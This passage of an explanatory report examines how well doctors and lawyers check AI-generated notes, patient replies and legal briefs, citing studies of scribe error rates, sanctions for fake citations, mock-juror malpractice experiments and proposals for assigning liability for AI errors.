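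This does not show that the physicians failed to read 15% of their notes. When they assessed 356 drafts for errors, they had no concerns about 68%, so they seem to have edited many notes that had nothing seriously wrong. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% across physicians. Specialty and writing style probably explain some of that range, and how carefully each physician read may explain some of the rest.

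Nineteen of the 356 drafts (5.3%) contained an error that the physician thought could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another put an improper dose in the treatment plan. The true rate could be higher, because the physicians assessed drafts from their own clinics and could report only the errors they noticed.

Taylor and colleagues suggest that hospitals track how many notes doctors leave unedited, to spot changes in vigilance. The number would need careful interpretation, because it would rise both if doctors stopped reading the notes and if the scribe improved.

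A hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast ran a 16-week trial of an ambient listening scribe with 100 clinicians, 43 of whom answered a survey. Memon, Brand and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, found that 47% of respondents had seen hallucinations, including invented medications, drug allergies and blood pressure readings. Even so, 88% thought the scribe produced good notes.

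One doctor in the trial expected colleagues to stop checking once they got used to the scribe, saying, "I know that busy doctors don't check things". Doctors are supposed to be able to catch a scribe's errors because they were at the appointment, but another doctor described finding unexpected material in a note and being unable to remember whether the patient had said it. That doctor ended up trusting the note, and said that double-checking it could take as long as writing it.

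The trial's abstract also states that clinicians accepted 58% of the scribe's outputs without modification. That figure measures how much of the wording in 21 drafts remained in the final notes, not how many notes doctors left unchanged.

British GPs who use AI scribes report large differences in how much of the output they correct. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 of these GPs, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of their documentation. 41% said they corrected nearly all of the scribe's documentation, while 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. The GPs who correct little may have better scribes, lower standards or less time, but the survey does not show which.

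In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) looked for errors without relying on doctors to notice them in their own notes. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, producing 565 notes. AI models listed possible errors, then two models from different companies tried to refute each one, with a third breaking ties. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. Two also recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly taken it back, much like the note that continued tacrolimus after the doctor had stopped it.

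Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, reviewed random samples of these errors and agreed with 32 of 33. But the total depends heavily on how strict the reviewer is. On a sample of the possible errors, the same model confirmed 9.3% when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which some clinics' systems would supply. Excluding the invented identities and dates that a record might have prevented, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

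Doctors face the same uncertainty about what counts as an error. A doctor who leaves a minor symptom out of a note may think the note is suitably brief, but an investigator who reads it after the patient has become ill may call it incomplete.

### How long a full check would take

Reviewing notes properly could take from a few minutes to half a working day, depending on what "properly" means. Taylor and colleagues asked each physician to assess ten drafts on each of two days. They took ten to be most of the notes from a day's clinic, but some doctors see twice as many patients.

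Suppose each note has 480 words and each consultation lasts 15 minutes. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, a doctor would need two minutes to read the note. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, so the transcript would contain about 2,250 words and take another nine minutes to read.

| Type of review | Time per note | 10 notes | 20 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skim for anything odd | 30 seconds | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
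| Read every word and compare it with memory | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Read the note and the full transcript | About 11 minutes | Nearly 2 hours | Nearly 4 hours |

These are rough estimates that leave out the time needed for corrections. Few doctors would have time to read the transcripts, which would take almost as long as seeing the patients again. Reading every word of the draft is more realistic, but it works only while the doctor remembers the appointment. The median physician in the Davis pilot started assessing a draft about four hours after the visit, and a quarter of the assessments started more than 21 hours after it.

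Close reading also rarely turns up anything serious. If 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, and errors in different notes are independent, the chance of at least one in a ten-note clinic is 1 − 0.947^10, or about 42%. On most days, then, a doctor who read every word would find no serious errors and could have skimmed without missing any. After a few months of this, a conscientious doctor could easily start to skim.

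Healthed's *Four in 10 doctors use AI scribes, and some advocates are worried* describes a dilemma in which checking the notes meticulously would probably use up the time saved, while not checking them would fill the health system with unreliable data. This probably overstates the problem for most clinics, because reading ten notes in 20 minutes should still be quicker than writing them. But if a clinic uses the time saved to book more patients, its doctors will have less time to check a larger number of notes.

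### Drafted replies to patients

Many health systems let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some now use a model to draft the replies. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a 2025 simulation in which Biro and colleagues tested how well doctors catch errors in these drafts. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it.

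For each of the four faulty drafts, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the error. On average, physicians sent two-thirds of the faulty drafts uncorrected, and only one caught all four errors. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. The study was small, and physicians may take more care with patients they know, but the result is worrying because the task closely resembles their normal work.

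In live use, clinicians ignore most of these drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed automatic logs of what 75 health professionals in New York City did in a medical records system, and found that they used the drafts only 19.4% of the time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots used few drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

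Doctors do not send every draft the software produces. But rejecting most drafts protects against errors less than it seems to, because doctors presumably keep the ones that look right, and those contain the errors they miss. The tool can also create extra reading. The New York system drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that never received a response.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors at a rural health system and concluded that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write the replies themselves. If so, a doctor can save time with the tool only by editing less than the drafts need. A manager who measures the tool's success in minutes saved would then reward doctors for incomplete review, probably without realising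 it.

The patient is most likely to see a faulty reply but is poorly placed to recognise it, because they wrote to the doctor about something they didn't know. The health system could compare drafts with sent messages, but that would show only which replies went out unedited, and a clinician would still have to judge which of those were wrong.

### Information that never reaches the reviewer

A doctor or lawyer can review a document carefully and still miss an error if the relevant information was lost before it reached them. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes simulated appointments in which an interpreter made 20 errors, such as leaving out a patient's remark about not hearing well. One AI scribe carried 11 of these errors into its notes, and another carried 12.

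Ten of the errors concerned what the patient had said. One scribe repeated eight of these and the other repeated all ten. They repeated only three and two, respectively, of the ten errors about what the doctor had said, presumably because they had access to the doctor's original words. A human note-taker who did not speak the patient's language would have made the same mistakes, so they don't really reflect a fault in the scribes. But the doctor could not have found the errors by reviewing the note, because it matched everything the doctor had heard.

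Software that summarises a long medical record before an appointment can leave out a past reaction to penicillin even if everything in the summary is true. The doctor would have to read the whole record to discover the gap, which is what the summary was meant to avoid. A triage tool that ranks patients' messages by urgency can cause harm even if the doctor reads every message carefully, because the doctor may read an urgent message two days late if the tool puts it at the bottom of the queue.

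AI scribes already filter the information that later doctors receive. A doctor in the Gold Coast trial said that when a consultation covered several problems, the scribe sometimes emphasised the minor ones. The doctor who held the consultation can correct this, but if they only skim the note before signing it, the next doctor, who was not there, may take it as fact. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* (2026) warns that errors can spread as clinicians copy old notes into new ones and use them for later decisions, billing and legal evidence.

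Lawyers have a partial solution. In large lawsuits, software often sorts millions of documents by relevance, and people read only those near the top. The legal team can also read a random sample of the documents the software rejected. If they read 300 and find nothing relevant, they can be about 95% confident that less than 1% of the rejected documents are relevant, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. A hospital could do the same with low-priority messages or with the records behind its summaries. But it would have to pay someone to read material it bought the software to avoid reading, and no doctor could do this alone.

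### Errors from specialist legal tools

Lawyers who would never trust ChatGPT may check a model's answer less carefully when it comes from Westlaw or Lexis. The AI tools on these services share a brand with databases that display the judge's own words, but the tools generate new descriptions of the cases.

In *United States v. Farris* (Sixth Circuit, 2026), a court-appointed lawyer, Steven Howe, was appealing a drug offender's sentence. By his own account, a staff member uploaded documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which drafted the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges first became suspicious because the file he submitted was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

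Every authority they questioned was real, so searching for the case names would not have revealed the brief's errors. Three quotations were fake. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in an earlier case, *United States v. Washington*, when the court had in fact upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded that he was a supervisor.

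Howe could probably have read both cases in a small part of the six hours he spent on the draft, so lack of time does not explain the mistake very well. He seems to have spent those hours adding to the text, as an editor might, instead of checking what it was based on. A polished draft encourages this because a reader can notice gaps in the prose without noticing errors in the sources.

The judges refused to pay Howe for the appeal, removed him from the case and sent their opinion to the court's chief judge to consider disciplining him. They noted that he had practised for 40 years without being disciplined and had been candid about his error. His client, who was not at fault for the error, had to wait for a new lawyer to file new briefs.

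The source of the errors is less clear in a Pennsylvania trademark case, *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*. *Lawyer Hit With $4,000 Sanction For AI's Fake Cites* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that one of the "most premier and frequently utilized legal research tools" created eight fake citations. According to Judge Kearney's opinion, the New York lawyer who led the drafting said that her law clerk mainly used Lexis+ AI and another Lexis product, Protégé. The judge did not determine which tool had produced the errors. He called them hallucinations, but the errors he described included cases that did not support the argument, cases from the wrong jurisdictions and inaccurate quotations.

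The lawyer had asked the clerk to "double confirm" the citations and accepted the clerk's assurance that this was done. The opposing lawyers flagged one false quotation, and the judge's staff found the other problems. When the judge demanded an explanation, the lawyer asked the clerk for notes on each case and ran them through two programs that detect AI-written text. Kearney observed that even then, the lawyer did not say in her response that she had examined the cases herself.

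Other lawyers have used AI to check AI. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, describes a sanctioned lawyer who said he had checked his citations with "an AI-assisted legal research tool". Such a check can be useful, but the lawyer needed to know whether the tool had looked for each case, compared the quotations or assessed what the court had decided. Without knowing that, he was deferring to the second tool about whether he could rely on the first.

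In *Farris*, the judges warned that even trusted companies' tools can cause inaccuracies, citing the Magesh study, in which older legal tools had error rates of 17% to 33%. *Farris* and the Pennsylvania case show that in late 2025 lawyers were still filing documents with errors after using specialist tools, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Blame for the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a general version of this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She argued that this protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash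 of Air France Flight 447.

Her argument fits clinical notes well. *Unseen Risks of Clinical Speech-to-Text Systems* points out that clinicians are legally responsible for the accuracy of notes, while vendors control how the system works and when it changes. Ontario doctors did not decide that accuracy should count for 4% of a vendor's score, and doctors employed by hospitals may not control how many patients they see in a day.

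It fits the lawyers less well. Howe could have read two cases, and courts have good reason to blame someone who could have prevented an error and did not. In the Pennsylvania case, the New York lawyer responded to the errors by firing the law clerk, the most junior person involved. Kearney called this a "misallocation of responsibility" and made the lawyer pay $4,000 herself instead of letting her firm pay. But a lawyer who receives a brief on the day it is due has much less control than Howe did, and the companies that sold the research tools were not parties to either case.

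In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can then make matters worse by giving governments a reason to adopt flawed tools and by shifting responsibility onto the people who operate them. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before relying on it.

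One reply is that imperfect review is better than none. The physicians in Biro's simulation caught about a third of the faulty drafts, and without their review every error would have gone through. Waiting for proof could also delay useful tools. In the Gold Coast trial, 84% of the clinicians who responded said the scribe made them more efficient, and 79% said it improved their consultations by letting them focus on the patient.

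These are good reasons to keep human reviewers, but they don't fully answer Green's argument. If an institution tests its tools less because it expects people to catch the errors, patients could be worse off with a reviewer who catches a third of them than with thorough testing and no reviewer. Ontario may be an example, though the audit does not establish why Supply Ontario gave accuracy so little weight. The agency maintains that its mandatory and scored criteria, taken together, gave accuracy enough weight.

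Hospitals could produce some of the evidence Green asks for at fairly low cost. Audit logs like those in the New York study may show how long a doctor had a note open before signing it, which a signature does not. The logs can't prove that a doctor read a note, however long it was open, but a note open for only two seconds almost certainly went unread. If most of a clinic's doctors sign within seconds, it is probably because the schedule leaves no time for review. A hospital that used the logs to discipline individual doctors without changing the schedule would be doing what Elish described.

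## Is a clinician liable for following a model or for overruling it?

A clinician can be liable for either, if the patient comes to harm and a competent colleague would have decided differently. A court judges the decision knowing what happened to the patient, which the clinician could not know when accepting or rejecting the model's advice. Courts have decided very few cases of this kind, and the NHS has only recently received its first AI-related claims. Most evidence about how such cases might end comes from experiments in which members of the public acted as jurors.

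### How courts set the standard of care

A clinician who treats a patient owes them a duty of care, so in a negligence claim the two sides mostly argue about whether the clinician fell below the standard of care and whether that caused the injury.

American courts traditionally judged doctors by custom, meaning what doctors ordinarily do. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports that courts have since moved towards reasonableness, meaning what a competent physician would do in the circumstances with the available knowledge and resources. A jury usually applies the standard after hearing experts hired by each side.

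Suppose most doctors in a city skim their AI scribes' notes before signing them. Under a pure test of custom, a doctor who missed a wrong dose by skimming could defend herself by showing that her colleagues skim too, but a test of reasonableness would also require her to explain why skimming was good enough.

In England a judge decides negligence claims against clinicians without a jury. Under the *Bolam* test, from a 1957 case, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have acted the same way. The later *Bolitho* case added that their opinion must be logically defensible. Browne Jacobson's *Damned if they do, damned if they don’t* applies both tests to a clinician who follows bad AI advice. The court would consider whether relying on the AI was logical and whether a responsible body of medical opinion supported it. The skimming doctor might therefore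 satisfy *Bolam* because colleagues skim too, but a judge could still find the shared habit logically indefensible.

### Following and overruling

A clinician may follow or overrule a model, and the model may be right or wrong.

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician follows it | The decision usually does no harm, so the patient has nothing to sue over | The patient may come to harm, and the court asks whether relying on the model was reasonable |
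| Clinician overrules it | The patient may come to harm, and the court asks whether rejecting the advice was reasonable | The clinician has prevented an error, and usually nobody sues |

When a clinician follows a model that is wrong, their liability depends largely on whether they could have noticed the error. The doctor whose scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus" had decided during the appointment to stop the drug, so she could hardly argue that signing the note was reasonable. A doctor whose software missed a very faint tumour on an X-ray has a better defence, because a careful colleague might not have seen it either.

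Courts see a biased sample of the decisions in which clinicians overrule a model. If a radiologist correctly dismisses 19 false alarms and then wrongly dismisses a real one, only the last patient has a claim. Whether that mistake was unreasonable depends partly on how often the software raises false alarms, but the 19 correct dismissals won't have led to lawsuits.

Clinicians also risk liability if they don't use the software. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, considered the case of a radiologist who refuses to use a system that is good at finding cancerous tumours. According to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a patient might successfully criticise the radiologist if the refusal did not withstand logical analysis. This argument will get stronger for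 any task on which models outperform physicians.

### What mock jurors decided about missed scans

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues tested how people judge a radiologist who overrules a model that was right. In their 2025 study in NEJM AI, 1,334 members of the public each read about one of two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage, and in the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer and the patient died. Participants said whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers counted a "no" as siding with the patient.

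Each case had five versions, which the researchers assigned at random. The figures below are the shares of participants who sided with the patient, as reported in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*

| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 63.5% |
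| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34% | 56.4% |
| The AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

In the brain-bleed case, the radiologist who missed the bleed fared worse if the AI had caught it. The share siding with the patient was almost 17 percentage points higher than with no AI (p = 0.01). When the AI had missed the bleed too, the share was 50%, compared with 56.3% with no AI. That difference could easily be due to chance, so the radiologist did not clearly benefit.

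Telling participants the AI's error rate changed this. The 1% figure is the false omission rate: of the scans the AI cleared, the share that show the abnormality. Participants who knew it were more forgiving when the AI and the radiologist had made the same mistake, perhaps because they assumed a bleed was hard to see if such accurate software missed it. The 50% figure is the false discovery rate, the share of the AI's flags that are false. Telling participants this figure brought the brain-bleed result back to about the level without AI. The effects in the lung-cancer case were smaller and, with roughly 135 people reading each version, could be due to chance.

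In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think AI "is magic and gets everything perfect". Participants who learned that AI makes mistakes sympathised more with a radiologist who had contradicted it.

Participants may have sympathised too much with the radiologist. If half of an AI's flags are false, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed before the radiologist looks at it, which is a strong reason to look very carefully. Some participants may have heard "50%" and concluded that the software was useless. In a real trial, the patient's lawyer would presumably explain this, and the error rate might then help the radiologist less.

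A doctor also needs a measured error rate to use this defence. The figure would need to cover the version of the software the doctor used and patients like the one who sued. Vendors are often best placed to supply it.

### Reading the scan twice

A follow-up by Bernstein and his colleagues, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, examined whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. In the study, 282 people read about a 50-year-old who arrived at an emergency department with symptoms of a possible stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots, which made the bleed worse and caused permanent brain damage.

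In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and then again with the AI's result. Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) after a single reading and 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who used no AI.

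The two versions differed in how often the radiologist looked and in whether the radiologist had formed a view before seeing the AI's, so the study can't separate their effects. If participants were impressed by the radiologist forming a view first, a hospital could get much of the benefit by having its software save the radiologist's initial reading.

The diagnosis and the injury were the same across the versions, so participants were crediting the radiologist for a better process. Negligence law is supposed to work that way, but the process may not protect patients. In the dermatology experiment by Xu and colleagues, having physicians diagnose before they saw the AI's suggestion made no difference to their final accuracy. Double reading might reduce a hospital's legal risk without catching any more bleeds, and radiologists would spend longer on each scan.

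Both studies concerned software that reads images, not language models. The mock jurors answered questions about a short description, while real jurors hear opposing experts and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial, as Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes, though lawyers negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. The results apply less to England, where a judge would decide.

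Doctors may react to the risk anyway. Grayson Baird, a co-author of both studies, worries that radiologists have too much incentive to agree with AI, and that patients then go through needless tests. In the stroke case, agreeing with a false alarm could do more harm than a needless test, because a patient with a clot and no bleed might lose the chance of treatment with t-PA.

### When the advice concerns treatment

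In a study by Tacconelli and colleagues, participants read about a patient with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened after a doctor gave her either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one. The hospital's AI system had recommended one of these doses, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

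The sample included 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide a case, so the physicians stood in for those experts.

| Dose the doctor gave | US adults | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
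| Non-standard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | About 6.1 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The Americans rated doctors 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended the dose they gave, whichever dose it was. They rated doctors 0.29 points higher for giving the standard dose, whether the doctors followed the AI or overruled it. Doctors therefore got the highest ratings when the AI recommended the standard dose and they gave it, and the lowest when they overruled that recommendation. When the AI recommended the non-standard dose, the Americans rated accepting and rejecting it about equally.

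Legal scholars had worried that malpractice law would discourage doctors from taking unconventional advice from AI, even when it was good. These results suggest otherwise. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reported similar results from 2,000 American adults given the same scenario. The German physicians gave even more weight to the AI when the dose was non-standard. An English judge who relies on medical experts might therefore be influenced by AI at least as much as a jury would be, though nobody has tested this.

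The differences are modest. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so most groups considered even the least popular decision fairly defensible, and a gap of 0.4 points might not change a verdict. The experiment also used only one scenario, in which the hospital had already adopted the AI as a routine tool. A doctor who consulted a chatbot on her own phone might get less credit for following it.

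A language model would also give reasons for its recommendation, a kind of evidence that the scenarios in these experiments did not include. If a chatbot had written three clear paragraphs on why a patient needed a scan, the patient's lawyer could read them to the jury. That could make a doctor who ignored them look careless, unless the reasons were visibly poor.

### Who should pay

Research on public attitudes suggests that doctors will get most of the blame. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) quotes Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. They thought this was because people see the human operator as controlling the technology. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes the same tendency.

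In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient even though the physician used it as intended. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA would instead hold manufacturers and vendors responsible, along with any hospital, insurer or other party that required the doctor to use the product. The AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limits and performance data.

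Protecting doctors from liability is easiest to justify for mistakes they have no realistic way to catch. Bettelheim cites legal and medical experts who warn that a triage system might misjudge how urgent a case is without the attending doctor knowing. The AMA raises the possibility that a system makes a plausible treatment recommendation from incomplete laboratory results, which the doctor may be unable to verify. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports the AMA's general principle that accountability should follow whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm.

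*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that an AMA issue brief from October also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. These clauses can require a hospital or practice to cover a vendor's losses when a patient sues. A law that made vendors liable would change little if they could pass the cost back to their customers by contract.

eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* (2026) reports a narrower proposal from Britain's Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors in legal disputes. The society fears that doctors will become a "liability sink" for AI mistakes and wants the law to treat AI tools as products under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. Its examples of such mistakes are a tool missing a lung tumour on a chest X-ray and one recommending too high a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Under the Act, a patient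 must prove that a product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

This would make it easier to sue a developer, though proving a defect could still be difficult. If a vendor discloses that its software misses 1% of tumours and it does miss 1%, the vendor can argue that the product was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect. The warfarin error might be easier to present as a defect.

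Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring how AI systems perform, because hospitals can't easily find flaws in them. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Newsweek that hospitals and the leading AI companies were also in a "standoff" over who controls AI agents, which are more autonomous, and who is responsible for them. He said the health system is currently responsible when something goes wrong.

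Device makers have focused on regulation. Their American trade group, AdvaMed, wants the Food and Drug Administration to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI. It opposes post-sale monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. But less monitoring would leave hospitals, patients and courts with less evidence about how often a tool fails.

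### Whether a shield would make doctors less careful

The main objection to protecting doctors from liability is that they would have less reason to check the model's output. The law firm JMW replied that the Medical Protection Society's calls for reform were "misplaced". In *AI in the NHS*, JMW argues that clinicians must use their own judgement to verify a suggested treatment plan, and that the law has adapted to new medical techniques before. If a doctor could sign a wrong warfarin dose and leave the manufacturer to pay, the doctor would have less to lose by missing the error, despite being the last person able to stop it.

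The seriousness of this problem depends on what "as intended" means. Most vendors tell doctors to review the output. If a court counted that review as part of using the model as intended, a doctor who signed without reviewing would lose the protection of the AMA's proposed law, so doctors would still have a reason to check. But vendors could then write instructions so demanding that almost no busy doctor followed them, and the law would protect hardly anyone.

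The threat of damages may also affect doctors less than the objection assumes, since insurers or NHS schemes pay most awards. Doctors can still lose their jobs or licences, and a law about damages need not change that. But companies may have little financial reason to fix errors if doctors and hospitals always pay for them.

The AMA's case is persuasive for triage systems and hidden data, where the doctor had no way to check. It is much weaker for a note or letter that the doctor could have read in two minutes. General legal protection for AI errors would cover both, so legislators would do better to ask whether the doctor had the information and time to catch the mistake. If the hospital's schedule left too little time, the hospital should be held responsible for that.

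### What existing law provides

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the taskforce concluded English law can resolve most disputes about AI liability without special legislation. The statement does not bind courts, but English judges have directly adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI*.

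AI has no legal personality, so the taskforce considered the liability of the people and organisations around it. Courts will need expert evidence on what a reasonable professional would have done, and the answer will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific". A professional who does not understand a tool well enough will struggle to show that they used it with reasonable care. Clyde & Co, a firm that advises insurers and healthcare providers, recommends that clinicians record why they used a chatbot, what they asked it and why they agreed with its answer.

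An NHS trust that uses AI for diagnosis keeps a non-delegable duty of care, meaning it cannot transfer that duty to a supplier. Clyde & Co concludes that a trust is therefore unlikely to escape liability by arguing that its tool was defective. The trust might later recover the damages from the developer, especially if their contract provides for this.

The patient must still prove causation. If a doctor misused a chatbot, the court has to work out what would probably have happened if the doctor had used it carefully. That may be difficult, because the same question can produce a different answer on another day, and the vendor may have replaced the version the doctor used.

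A patient is in the weakest position when the doctor reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong. The negligence claim against the doctor fails because the doctor did not breach the standard of care. The patient might sue the developer instead, but the 1987 Act does not clearly cover software that isn't part of a physical product. It might cover a scanner with built-in AI, but probably not a chatbot. The taskforce also thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for harm they could not foresee. The Law Commission, which reviews English law, plans to consult on changing the definition of a product.

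NHS Resolution's September 2026 guidance likewise treats *Bolam* and *Bolitho* as the governing tests. It tells clinicians to check an AI result before making a clinical decision, as they would any other test result. In a dispute, lawyers may ask whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately, used it in line with training and regulatory approval, and took account of its known limitations. The guidance also tells organisations to make sure that manufacturers carry enough indemnity cover. An organisation that agrees to bear the manufacturer's risk may take on additional liability.

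The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published its recommendations the same month. Its members had agreed early on that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption, according to minutes from the National AI Commission. But the summary from Britain's medicines and devices regulator, MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), includes no change to liability law. The commission recommended that new models start under close supervision and that regulators monitor them for as long as they are in use. It also wanted the public to be able to look up safety information about individual devices, which could help in court by giving both sides better evidence of how often a tool fails.

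Under American law, developers may be able to avoid liability through their licence agreements. Bettelheim reports that in a 2023 Alabama wrongful-death case about a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. Any vendor can include such a clause, even if its product gives the doctor little chance to make a real decision. The ruling comes from one state and would be hard to apply to a system like Doctronic's, which can renew a prescription without a doctor's decision.

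Experts disagree about how American courts will assign liability for AI. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the double-reading study, expects software companies to be better able to protect themselves from liability, according to AJMC (2026). Both could be right if courts hold companies liable when they deal directly with the public and let them shift the risk when they sell to hospitals.

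### What malpractice insurance covers

A liability rule helps an injured patient only if someone can pay. For NHS patients, NHS Resolution's schemes mostly ensure that someone can, and they also cover research and pilot projects that involve treating NHS patients. For private patients, it depends on the wording of the clinician's insurance policy or indemnity arrangement.

Many insurance policies may not mention AI. Clyde & Co warns of "silent AI" exposure, where a policy neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes losses from AI-assisted decisions. Suppose a private doctor copies a wrong dose from a chatbot. The doctor will say that prescribing is an ordinary professional service and the policy covers it. The insurer might reply that it priced the policy for the doctor's own judgement. Their dispute could delay the patient's compensation by months.

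Insurers could end the uncertainty by expressly covering AI use, excluding it, or covering it only if the clinician checks the output. The last option rewards care, but it could leave patients without compensation when the clinician was most clearly at fault. An insurer could avoid this by paying the patient and then charging the careless clinician a higher premium.

Some AI companies are now buying their own liability insurance. Doctronic, for example, has obtained malpractice insurance for its work in Utah, which Anderson sees as a possible sign that more technology companies will accept shared liability. An insurer that covers an AI company directly has a reason to study how often the company's system makes mistakes, and can raise the premium if mistakes become more frequent.

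Lawyers' insurance policies generally cover money that clients lose through a lawyer's negligence, and they commonly exclude fines and other penalties. A lawyer who cites invented cases in a filing may therefore have to pay the court's sanction personally, even if the insurer defends a later claim by the client. To win that claim, the client would usually have to show that the lost case had some value. If the case was hopeless anyway, the fake citations may have cost the client little beyond legal fees.

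According to DAC Beachcroft, an insurance law firm, the taskforce said in its statement that a barrister who leaves a model's invented authorities in written submissions breaches their duty of care and may be in contempt of court. DAC Beachcroft expects insurers of professional practices to ask how their clients use AI and what checks they have in place. Insurers could put those questions to small practices that no court or regulator has looked at, but an application form shows only what a practice says it does. To find out whether lawyers read the cases they cite, an insurer would have to audit a sample of the practice's filings.

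## Must clients, patients and courts be told that a model was used?

A disclosure rule applies to a particular brief, bill or appointment, whereas an insurer's application form covers a practice's general habits. Disclosure can serve three purposes. It can make consent possible, because a patient who learns that software will record the appointment can refuse. It can make checking easier, because an opposing expert who learns that a model did a calculation can repeat it. It can also establish responsibility, because a lawyer who certifies that every case in a brief exists takes responsibility for the citations, whether or not a model found them. Few existing rules serve all three purposes.

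### Courts that ask about AI use

The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires lawyers who prepare a brief with generative AI to disclose this on the first page. The judge can also order them to identify which parts they prepared with it. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) compares this rule with several others. It is an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales.

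A May 2025 order by José Arteaga, a federal magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, requires anyone who uses generative AI for a filing to identify exactly which portions it produced, name the tool and explain how they used it. They must also certify that they verified every citation to the law or the record.

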